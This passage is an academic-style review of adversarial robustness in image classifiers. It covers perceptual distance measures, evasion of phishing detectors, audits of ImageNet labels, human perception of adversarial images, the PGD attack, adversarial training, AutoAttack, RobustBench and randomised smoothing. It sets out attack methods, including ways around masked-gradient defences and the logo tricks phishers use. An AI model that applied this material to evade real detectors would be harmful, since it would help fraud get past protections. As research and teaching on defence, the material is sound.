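Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether this matches what people see by showing online workers an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven types of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers correlated strongly with LPIPS distance (r = 0.94). But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could still be far off for a single picture. The workers also saw each picture for only one second, and a careful examiner would presumably notice more.

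Norms give very different distances to warped, recoloured and noisy pictures that people find about equally hard to tell from the originals. LPIPS gives them similar distances, so a single bound can cover them all. Laidlaw and colleagues used this to train a network on perceptually small changes, and compared it with others on a hundred categories from ImageNet:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Whichever of five changes works | Perceptual attack |
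|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against perceptual changes | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The last network did best against the five kinds of change even though it had trained on none of them, but it lost 16.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The final column shows that even the best network got almost everything wrong when the attacker searched the LPIPS set directly.

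Using the best available measures of visual similarity to test how far neural networks can be trusted is also circular, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018, because those measures rely on neural networks themselves.

LPIPS makes distance better match what people notice, but limiting attacks by LPIPS distance still assumes that attackers must go unnoticed. A conspicuous sticker on a stop sign may lie outside the LPIPS set, as it may lie outside a small norm ball, even though people will still see a stop sign. LPIPS has no obvious counterpart for programs.

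### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data.

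In a small subset of the remaining pages, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. A record in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which seems to describe the same pages, lists 25 cases of a restyled company name, 23 of a blurred logo and 20 of cropping. Anyone could see such changes by comparing these pages with the real ones, and many of the changes would be large in any norm.

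Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but an attacker who is paying for people's time may well prefer a faster method that uses more queries. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also have obstacles that a lone classifier lacks. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, the first of which are meant to block attacks at scale, and it doesn't respond instantly.

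Apruzzese and colleagues concede that this evidence can't prove a negative. The 9,000 pages were those the detector was uncertain about, so the sample left out any page it confidently misclassified. Incident databases have a similar gap because they contain only what victims notice and report. Grosse et al. could assemble only 32 AI security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, and the published reports lacked the details needed to investigate the attackers' motives.

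Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, filled part of the gap by examining pages that detectors had missed. They reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors, from a collection of 451,514 real phishing pages. For the four detectors that rely on logos, plainly visible differences accounted for between 35% and 76% of the misses. Some of these differences may not have been meant to evade detection. Up to 19% of a detector's misses involved an outdated logo, which a phisher could have copied without considering the detector.

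In the other misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Many scored just below the detector's similarity threshold, and one Facebook logo appeared to have changes in places that the detector relied on but people would easily overlook. Ji and colleagues think this could be a sign of deliberate adversarial manipulation, but it could also be ordinary variation between images, so it is only weak evidence of manipulation.

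Evidence from other areas of security is similar. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found that disguising code worked very well against detectors of malicious software packages. But training on disguised packages only slightly improved results on packages found in the wild, which suggests that real attackers make limited use of these disguises. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, and considers simple, blind changes more practical. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), people who run machine-learning systems worry most about poisoning and stolen models, while most research on attacks is about evasion.

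Gradient attacks are still useful for testing, because a gradient is only one way of searching the permitted set, and other methods can find the same errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random variations and keeps the best one, which is much the same search without the gradient. If a classifier has no errors in the permitted set, no search method will find one. The phishing evidence is a bigger problem for the norm ball itself, because a detector could resist every change of up to 8 steps and still miss a phishing page with a blurred logo.

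## Human judgement as the reference for images

A phishing page with a blurred logo works because people still recognise the logo. Nearly all research on image classifiers also relies on human judgement for its reference labels, but viewers disagree, and sometimes they can't tell what a picture shows.

### One photograph, three labels

Suppose a dataset labels a small, blurry photograph "horse", but of ten people who look at it, nine say "deer" and one says "horse". The reference label could be the dataset's label ("horse"), the majority's answer ("deer") or a single viewer's answer, which is probably "deer" but might be "horse". A classifier that answers "deer" is wrong by the dataset's label but right by the majority's answer. It agrees with 90% of the viewers, which is the most any classifier can achieve on this picture. Two viewers picked at random agree only 80% of the time, because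 both said "deer" in 36 of the 45 possible pairs.

A picture's label in a dataset may not come from a person describing the picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet's makers entered the name of each category into search engines and used the search term as the proposed label. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then picked out from a grid of results the pictures that contained an object of that category. Nobody asked them what a picture showed, and they didn't know the other categories. The categories included 24 breeds of terrier, so a worker could easily accept a picture of the wrong breed.

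Individual viewers also differ a good deal. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two people learned to recognise the categories and then labelled test pictures, with five guesses per picture. Against the dataset's labels, one had an error rate of 5.1% and the other 12.0%. Whether a classifier has reached "human accuracy" on ImageNet therefore depends on which person it is compared with.

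### What audits of ImageNet found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a network's predictions to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures as possibly mislabelled. Most researchers use the validation set for testing. Five workers looked at each flagged picture and could choose the dataset's label, an alternative label, both or neither. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five accepted the dataset's label. A majority preferred the alternative for 1,428 of them, saw both objects in 597 and saw neither in 293. The other 598 had no majority answer, so they would have no reference label if the majority's answer were used to set it.

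The real number of wrong labels is probably higher, because nobody checked the images that the program hadn't flagged. The same method found far fewer errors in simpler datasets, with 54 among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 15 among MNIST's.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues showed raters each picture with up to eight candidate labels. Raters answered "yes" for a label if they were 95% sure that the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure that it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers then combined five raters' answers using a statistical method that allowed for how reliable each rater seemed to be. This left 3,163 pictures with no label, which they discarded.

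On the remaining pictures, the dataset's own label was among the accepted ones 90.02% of the time. Two networks scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. So by the raters' judgement, the networks' answers were a marginally better guide to the pictures than the labels that researchers had been marking them against. (One of these networks had helped to propose the candidate labels, which may have favoured it, but the other had not.)

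For animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the dataset's label as a sixth rater, because it drew indirectly on expert websites and most people can't tell similar breeds apart. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a snake that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. For narrow categories like these, the correct label is a fact about the animal that untrained viewers often can't determine by looking, however many are asked.

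The seven trained annotators on that project reviewed the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any category. Tsipras and colleagues had found more than one category in about 22% of the 10,000 pictures they examined. Part of the increase arose because the annotators looked harder. Volkov and colleagues at first asked for every visible object, including things a few dozen pixels wide, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to objects that stand out on first viewing. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also identifies pictures for which different audits propose different corrections.

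The choice of label changes how classifiers compare. Under Volkov and colleagues' labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet's labels, stays at about 91%. But on the 2,763 pictures with a single category where the audit overturned the old label, GPT-5.4 gives the corrected answer 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. EVA-02 seems to have learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

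Tests of robustness also contain wrong labels. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. When two large models agreed on an answer, it differed from ImageNet-A's label 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the corrected labels of similar ImageNet pictures. Volkov and colleagues conclude that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. Their estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for pictures selected to be hard. Still, anyone who collects pictures because classifiers disagree with their labels will also collect pictures with wrong labels.

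### Can people be fooled as well?

If the correct label for an image is defined as what people see, then people can't be wrong about it, and no image can be adversarial for them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided this problem by separating viewers by viewing time. They used the judgement of people with unlimited time as the reference, and tested whether the images could fool people who saw them for about a fifteenth of a second.

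Elsayed et al. (2018) altered ImageNet pictures to mislead ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. In the main test, colour values changed by at most 32 out of 255, which is enough to be visible. In each session, participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of black-and-white noise that cut off further processing.

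The 38 participants made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered pictures. To check that the changes weren't merely spoiling the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also tried each pattern of changes upside down, which keeps its strength the same but breaks its fit with the picture. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down. In another test, with changes of up to 40 steps, both of the answers on offer were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's category more often than chance.

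Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category, and participants picked the one that looked more like a cat. Three such experiments had about 390 participants each.

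Even at 2 steps, participants made the choice the attacker intended slightly more often than chance: 52% of the time in the omelette-type experiment, where guessing gives 50%. A network that had not been used to make the pictures made that choice 85.3% of the time. When participants had to name what a picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps. So people can pick up a faint signal in the changes when nothing else guides their choice, but it doesn't affect the label they would give.

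Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect by designing the changes on a robust network, one trained on attacked pictures. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. Changes designed on the robust network led participants to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time, while changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

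| Experiment | Largest change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 steps per value, in the main test | 63–71 ms | More errors than on clean pictures |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2 steps per value, in the weakest test | Unlimited | 52% choose the attacker's way (chance: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 distance of 30 | 200 ms | About 90% leave the original category |

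The 90% figure from Gaziv and colleagues doesn't carry over to ordinary robustness tests, which usually allow smaller changes. Gaziv and colleagues call their changes small, and they are small compared with the L2 distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. But their pictures have 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and an L2 distance of 30 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255. That is two and a half times the common bound of 8. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that people still give the original label for about 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at the bound of 8.

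Whether the participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study made mistakes depends on the definition of an error. Gaziv and colleagues scored answers against the original picture's label, as the corrupted-instance definition does. But if most people see a crab in an altered picture of a dog, then by majority judgement the label is now "crab", and a classifier that answers "crab" is right under the error-region definition. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than asking people to look.

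### What people may answer

None of these experiments let participants say they couldn't tell. Someone who has to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane will choose one, so the experimenter records an answer the person may not believe.

This matters most for strange pictures, such as patterns resembling television static that a network confidently labels as an object. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the machine's label for such pictures. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and pictures. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled the choice of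 pictures and answers, agreement dropped to near chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because predicting a machine's label for a picture is a different task from saying what the picture shows. Only the second task can supply a reference label, and the correct answer for a picture of static is that it shows nothing.

This objection only partly applies to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. When they showed the same two pictures but changed the question from "which is more like a cat?" to "which is more like a truck?", people's choices changed too. A preference for the cleaner or brighter picture couldn't produce that change. But choosing the more cat-like of two omelettes is a much weaker judgement than calling an omelette a cat.

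### Features that predict the label but that people ignore

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation for why networks respond so strongly to patterns that people barely register. As Veerabadran and colleagues summarise it, networks exploit features that predict the label but don't define the object, and people may be far less sensitive to those features. On this account the network hasn't malfunctioned, because a faint texture that goes with "deer" in the training photographs can predict the label as well as antlers do. An attacker can then add that texture to a picture of a horse without changing the horse's shape.

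ImageNet contains visible examples of such features. Some of its pictures are labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, although most viewers consider the military uniform the main object. Tsipras and colleagues found that networks still tend to predict "pickelhaube". They suggest that the networks have learned that uniforms often appear in pictures with that label, while helmets seldom appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". In 650 of 2,156 pictures with several objects, most viewers picked a main object other than the labelled one. On those 650, the networks matched the dataset's label far more often than a random choice among the objects would.

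Beyer and colleagues measured the same tendency in pictures labelled as desktop computers. These pictures usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet categories. A classifier that named one of the correct objects at random would match the dataset's label about 30% of the time, but two leading networks matched it 71% of the time. The pictures therefore contain cues to the search term that found them. These cues come from how ImageNet's makers collected pictures, so they show that networks use predictive features that people disregard, but not that adversarial changes consist of such features.

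According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Nic Ford and colleagues offered a rival explanation that needs no special features. They argued that any classifier that makes some errors on noisy or naturally varied pictures must also misclassify some pictures close to ordinary ones, because the space of possible pictures has so many dimensions. People also make errors on noisy or varied pictures, so they should have adversarial pictures of their own. But this doesn't explain why people and networks would share them, and the 52% result suggests that they do share some, if faintly. Kim and colleagues proposed that the human visual system filters the signal out, but if so, a little still gets through.

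If Ilyas and colleagues are right and the texture really does predict "deer" across all photographs, then the altered horse's shape and texture are conflicting evidence, and nothing in the training data establishes that shape should take priority. The network's answer is a mistake because people decide what counts as a horse, and they go by shape. That is a good enough reason for a classifier meant to serve people, but the network doesn't learn to go by shape from the labels alone.

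### Do robust classifiers sort pictures as people do?

Training a classifier on images altered to fool it might teach it to categorize images as people do, since a network that has to withstand small changes can't rely on faint textures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether classifiers trained this way place the boundaries between categories where people do.

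They used "controversial stimuli", which are pictures built to make two classifiers disagree. A picture generator called BigGAN turns a list of numbers into a picture. For two robust classifiers f and g and two categories A and B, a search program adjusted the numbers to make

log f(A | x) + log g(B | x)

as large as possible, where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to category A for picture x. The sum is highest when f is sure that the picture shows, say, a lion and g is sure that it shows a race car. Four classifiers make six pairs, eight categories make 56 ordered pairs of targets, and the researchers kept three pictures for each combination, or 1,008 in all.

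Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, and ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two target categories and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. On pictures designed to target it, each classifier agreed with 48.6–51.3% of people's choices. A person's choice matched the majority of the other nine viewers 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choice only 45–55% of the time.

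### What the 50% can and cannot mean

The design forces those four scores to average 50%, so they are not four separate failures. The two classifiers behind a picture always give opposite answers, and the viewer has to pick one of them. Every choice agrees with exactly one classifier, so the pair averages 50% whatever people see. Each of the four classifiers appears in three of the six pairs, so their overall average must also be 50%. The published scores are 51.3, 50.8, 49.3 and 48.6, which average exactly 50.

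Reznik and colleagues reply that the design didn't force each classifier to 50%. They simulated viewers who shared one classifier's preferences, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The other three would have averaged about 38%, since each would have lost most of its comparisons with that one. So the experiment could have identified a classifier that sees as people do, but it found none among the four.

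However, this test can't tell four good classifiers from four bad ones. Even if all four agreed with people on 999 of every thousand pictures, the search program would look for the exceptions. When two classifiers disagree on one of those, at least one of them must be wrong, and the four would still score about 50% each.

Most viewers gave the same answer, often with certainty, though the design didn't guarantee that they would agree. They could have been guessing at shapeless blobs, as often happened in earlier work that Reznik and colleagues describe, where researchers set robust classifiers against each other by changing pixels directly. By the majority's judgement, each classifier is confidently wrong on roughly half of the 504 pictures that target it. This shows that such pictures exist and that a search can find hundreds of them, but it gives little indication of how common they are.

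Seventeen further robust classifiers provide a better test. They were not used to make the pictures, so their agreement with people is not fixed at 50%. On average they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, and the best of them reached 73.2%. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, 14 percentage points above the classifiers' average (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Agreement between individuals is the right benchmark for whether a classifier could pass for another participant, and none of the 17 could.

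The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the pictures were selected to divide robust classifiers, not to divide people. The 17 classifiers have much in common with the original four, including similar designs and training against the same kind of change. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as rarely as they agreed with participants, so classifiers of this kind are unusually erratic on these pictures. A balanced test would also include pictures optimised to split individual viewers, which Reznik and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do. The 14-point gap holds for these pictures but would presumably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

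### The evidence that robust training helps

Other experiments found that robust training brings networks closer to human vision. In one of the strongest, by Gaziv and colleagues, changes designed on a robust network altered what people saw, but changes designed on an ordinary network didn't. The match was incomplete, because people needed changes about twice as large as a robust network did to make the same share of errors. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, which compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones on controversial pictures based on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the robust classifier.

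Both sets of findings can be true. Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with people and with each other, but not with ordinary classifiers. Their results therefore show that robust training is not enough, but don't show how much it helps. They suggest it falls short because it controls a classifier's answers only close to the training photographs. The four classifiers had trained against changes of up to 4 steps per colour value. A generated picture that is half lion and half race car lies far outside that range, where the training does not directly constrain which category the classifier chooses.

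More robustness of the same kind may not close the gap. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack showed no significant tendency to agree more with people, although only a strong tendency would have been detectable with so few. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what pictures of each category look like, rather than only how to tell the categories apart. In the 2020 study, these classifiers predicted people's choices on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than standard ones did, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on ImageNet.

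## How robustness scores for image classifiers are computed

Researchers rank robust classifiers by their accuracy under attack. For n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the quantity they are trying to measure is

A = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

The bracket is 1 if the classifier f gives the altered picture its original label, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is therefore 1 only if f gives that label under every permitted change δ. A is the average of these minimums over all the pictures, and it equals one minus the corrupted-instance risk, with the test set's labels used in place of the true ones.

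Evaluators can't try every permitted change to a picture, so they run an attack and report robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly. If a classifier is right about 90 of 100 pictures before an attack and 60 after it, its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The ten pictures it got wrong at the start count as failures because leaving a picture unchanged is always permitted. If a second attack then causes errors on 10 of the remaining 60, robust accuracy falls to 50%, because a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under both attacks. The second attack can lower the score even if it is weaker than the first. If it caused errors on only those 10 pictures and 5 that the classifier also got wrong under the first attack, the classifier would get 75 pictures right under the second attack alone, but its robust accuracy would still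 be 50%.

A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on A. In the example, A could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs full knowledge of the network. It searches for a change that makes the loss as high as possible. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the original label. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives "horse" 10%, the loss is 2.30. Bartoldson and colleagues write one step as

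δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y))).

In words:

1. Start from a random change within the bound.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each of the 3,072 colour values whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result, meaning that any value that has gone past the bound moves back to it.
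5. Repeat from step 2.

If a pixel's red value is 120, the bound is 8 and the step is 2, the random start might put the value at 125. If the gradient points to a higher value, two steps take it to 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. The other values have also changed by then, so the gradient may have switched direction. If it has, the next step lowers the red value to 126. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the L∞ bound lets every value change by the full 8, however little that value matters.

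A single move takes less computation, but the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current picture. The slope can change a lot over a distance of 8 steps, so several short moves usually find a higher loss than one long move.

### Adversarial training

The same search can be used to train a network. Adversarial training chooses the network's internal numbers, θ, to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

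where E is the average over training pictures. The inner maximum is the attack. For each batch of pictures, PGD looks for the most damaging changes, and the training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The network has changed by the next batch, so the attack has to start again.

Bartoldson and colleagues used ten PGD steps per picture in adversarial training, which makes each round take about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. They also trained their best network on 300 million pictures made by image generators.

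Using less computation for the inner search can produce a network that isn't robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained against a one-step attack with a bound of 12 classified 80.23% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.00% under a stronger attack. A network can learn to defeat the one-step search without becoming robust, because the formula produces robustness only if the search gets reasonably close to the true maximum.

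### How defences came to be overrated

Attacks can also fail at test time for reasons unrelated to robustness. The best known is gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds an image's pixel values before classifying it. Tiny changes to the image then make no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Changes that cause misclassification may still exist, and an attacker may find them by searching without the gradient or by calculating it as if the rounding weren't there.

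*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how often later attacks found defences to be less robust than reported. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation, an early defence, with a better search for adversarial examples. Anish Athalye and colleagues then defeated seven defences, all from one 2018 conference, that made gradients uninformative. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and measured a lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

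Defences that use randomness are especially easy to overrate. One of these, diffusion-based purification, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image generator. According to Talluri, earlier tests calculated the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both mistakes, the measured robustness fell sharply.

Even without masking, the choice of attack affects the score. Reznik and colleagues list the scores of their four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 pictures, with a bound of 4/255. The last column uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks:

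| Network | Unaltered | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores runs from 1.6 to 4.3 points, but it can be wider. One of the training methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of 8.88 points. Because the gap varies, no fixed correction converts one score into the other.

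Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) showed in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that an attack can miss errors that its limits allow. They first limited only the total size of all the changes to an ImageNet picture (the L1 norm), and the attack fooled one network on 63.50% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. When they also stopped any single value from changing by more than 4 steps, the success rate rose to 67.25%. Every change allowed under both limits was also allowed under the first alone, so the first search must have missed errors that the second one found.

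### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in response to this history. It runs four attacks whose settings the evaluator doesn't have to tune, which removes one way of ending up with a weak test:

- **APGD on the usual loss** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD on a different loss** compares the network's raw score for the original label with its score for a wrong one, and divides by the spread among its top scores. The usual loss gives almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident, and a developer can produce that confidence just by multiplying all the scores by a large number. The division cancels the multiplication.
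- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that gets the picture across the boundary into another category. If that change is within the bound, the attack has succeeded.
- **Square** alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture, and a picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. *LipShiFT* (2025), which tests a network designed so that its robustness can be certified, reports AutoAttack scores, as is typical of recent work.

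Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't necessarily make a test much stronger. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on one network, the longer "plus" version of AutoAttack used over five times as much compute as the standard version and increased attack success by only 0.08%. That result is weak evidence about attacks of other kinds, however. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues, designed for a subtler form of masking, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

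RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack under fixed bounds. It generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, involve randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these features tend to make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. Its CIFAR-10 list includes four published defences that correctly classify 89–94% of unaltered pictures and 0.00–1.35% of attacked ones.

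The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which records any lower score from a later attack. A method called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but this suppression can also mask the gradient. An attack that replaced MeanSparse's operation with a smoother one when calculating the gradient lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the network in first place. RobustBench lists a similar fall, from 44.78% to 42.25%, on CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred categories.

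AutoAttack is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that testing one large ImageNet network on 1,000 pictures took 5.4 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Their alternative calculates one gradient per picture, without running an attack, and checks whether the network is most sensitive along the edges of objects, as they expect a robust network to be. Ranking 14 networks with ten pictures took about 18 seconds. Across several groups of networks, the method put about 84% of pairs in the same order as the attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to choose which networks to test fully, but not to replace the full test.

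The same researchers treat attack scores as references, not as the truth about robustness. Their data suggest that rankings are more stable than scores. For those 14 networks, 50-step PGD and AutoAttack ranked 88 of the 91 pairs (96.7%) in the same order, although the two tests used different bounds.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction, so certificates give a lower bound on A that no future attack can overturn. Talluri credits Jeremy Cohen and colleagues with establishing randomised smoothing, the best-known method for L2 changes.

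The method builds a new classifier, g, out of an existing one, f. To classify a picture, g makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every colour value of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f answers "horse" on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g answers "horse" for every picture whose L2 distance from the original is less than

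R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it.

The reason is that a small shift of the picture hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r/σ standard deviations. The probability of "horse" falls most if f's "horse" region ends at a flat boundary and the picture moves straight toward it. In that case the probability drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Even then, it stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

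For σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, or about 82 steps out of 255. Within this radius, an attacker could change one colour value by about 82 steps, or all 3,072 by about one and a half steps each. Changing every value by the usual 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 443 steps, or 1.74, so this certificate covers only a small part of the L∞ set used in most tests.

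The radius grows slowly as certainty increases. The evaluator doesn't know p exactly and estimates a lower limit from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. If f answered "horse" on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the evaluator could be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Reaching 1.74 in practice would take heavier noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

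The proof guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a certified prediction can be wrong. If f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a horse picture as "deer", g has a certificate for "deer" with the same radius it would have had for "horse". A classifier that makes the same prediction for every picture has a certificate of unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the prediction is both certified and equal to the label. They have also adapted certificates to programs, where the permitted changes differ from those for pictures.

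When a network has both a provable score and an attack score, A lies between them. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench from 2020 has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so A is known to within half a point. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Computer proofs also rely on the verification software being correct, and Talluri notes that a benchmark by He and colleagues exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

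### The best scores as of late 2026

The highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench that no later attack has reduced is 73.71%, at a bound of 8/255. It belongs to a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. The 2018 network by Madry and colleagues that made PGD training popular scores 44.04%, and the best entry from 2023 scores 71.07%. In July 2026, Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024.

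Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger networks and more data will be enough to make classifiers fully robust. They trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated that scores would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

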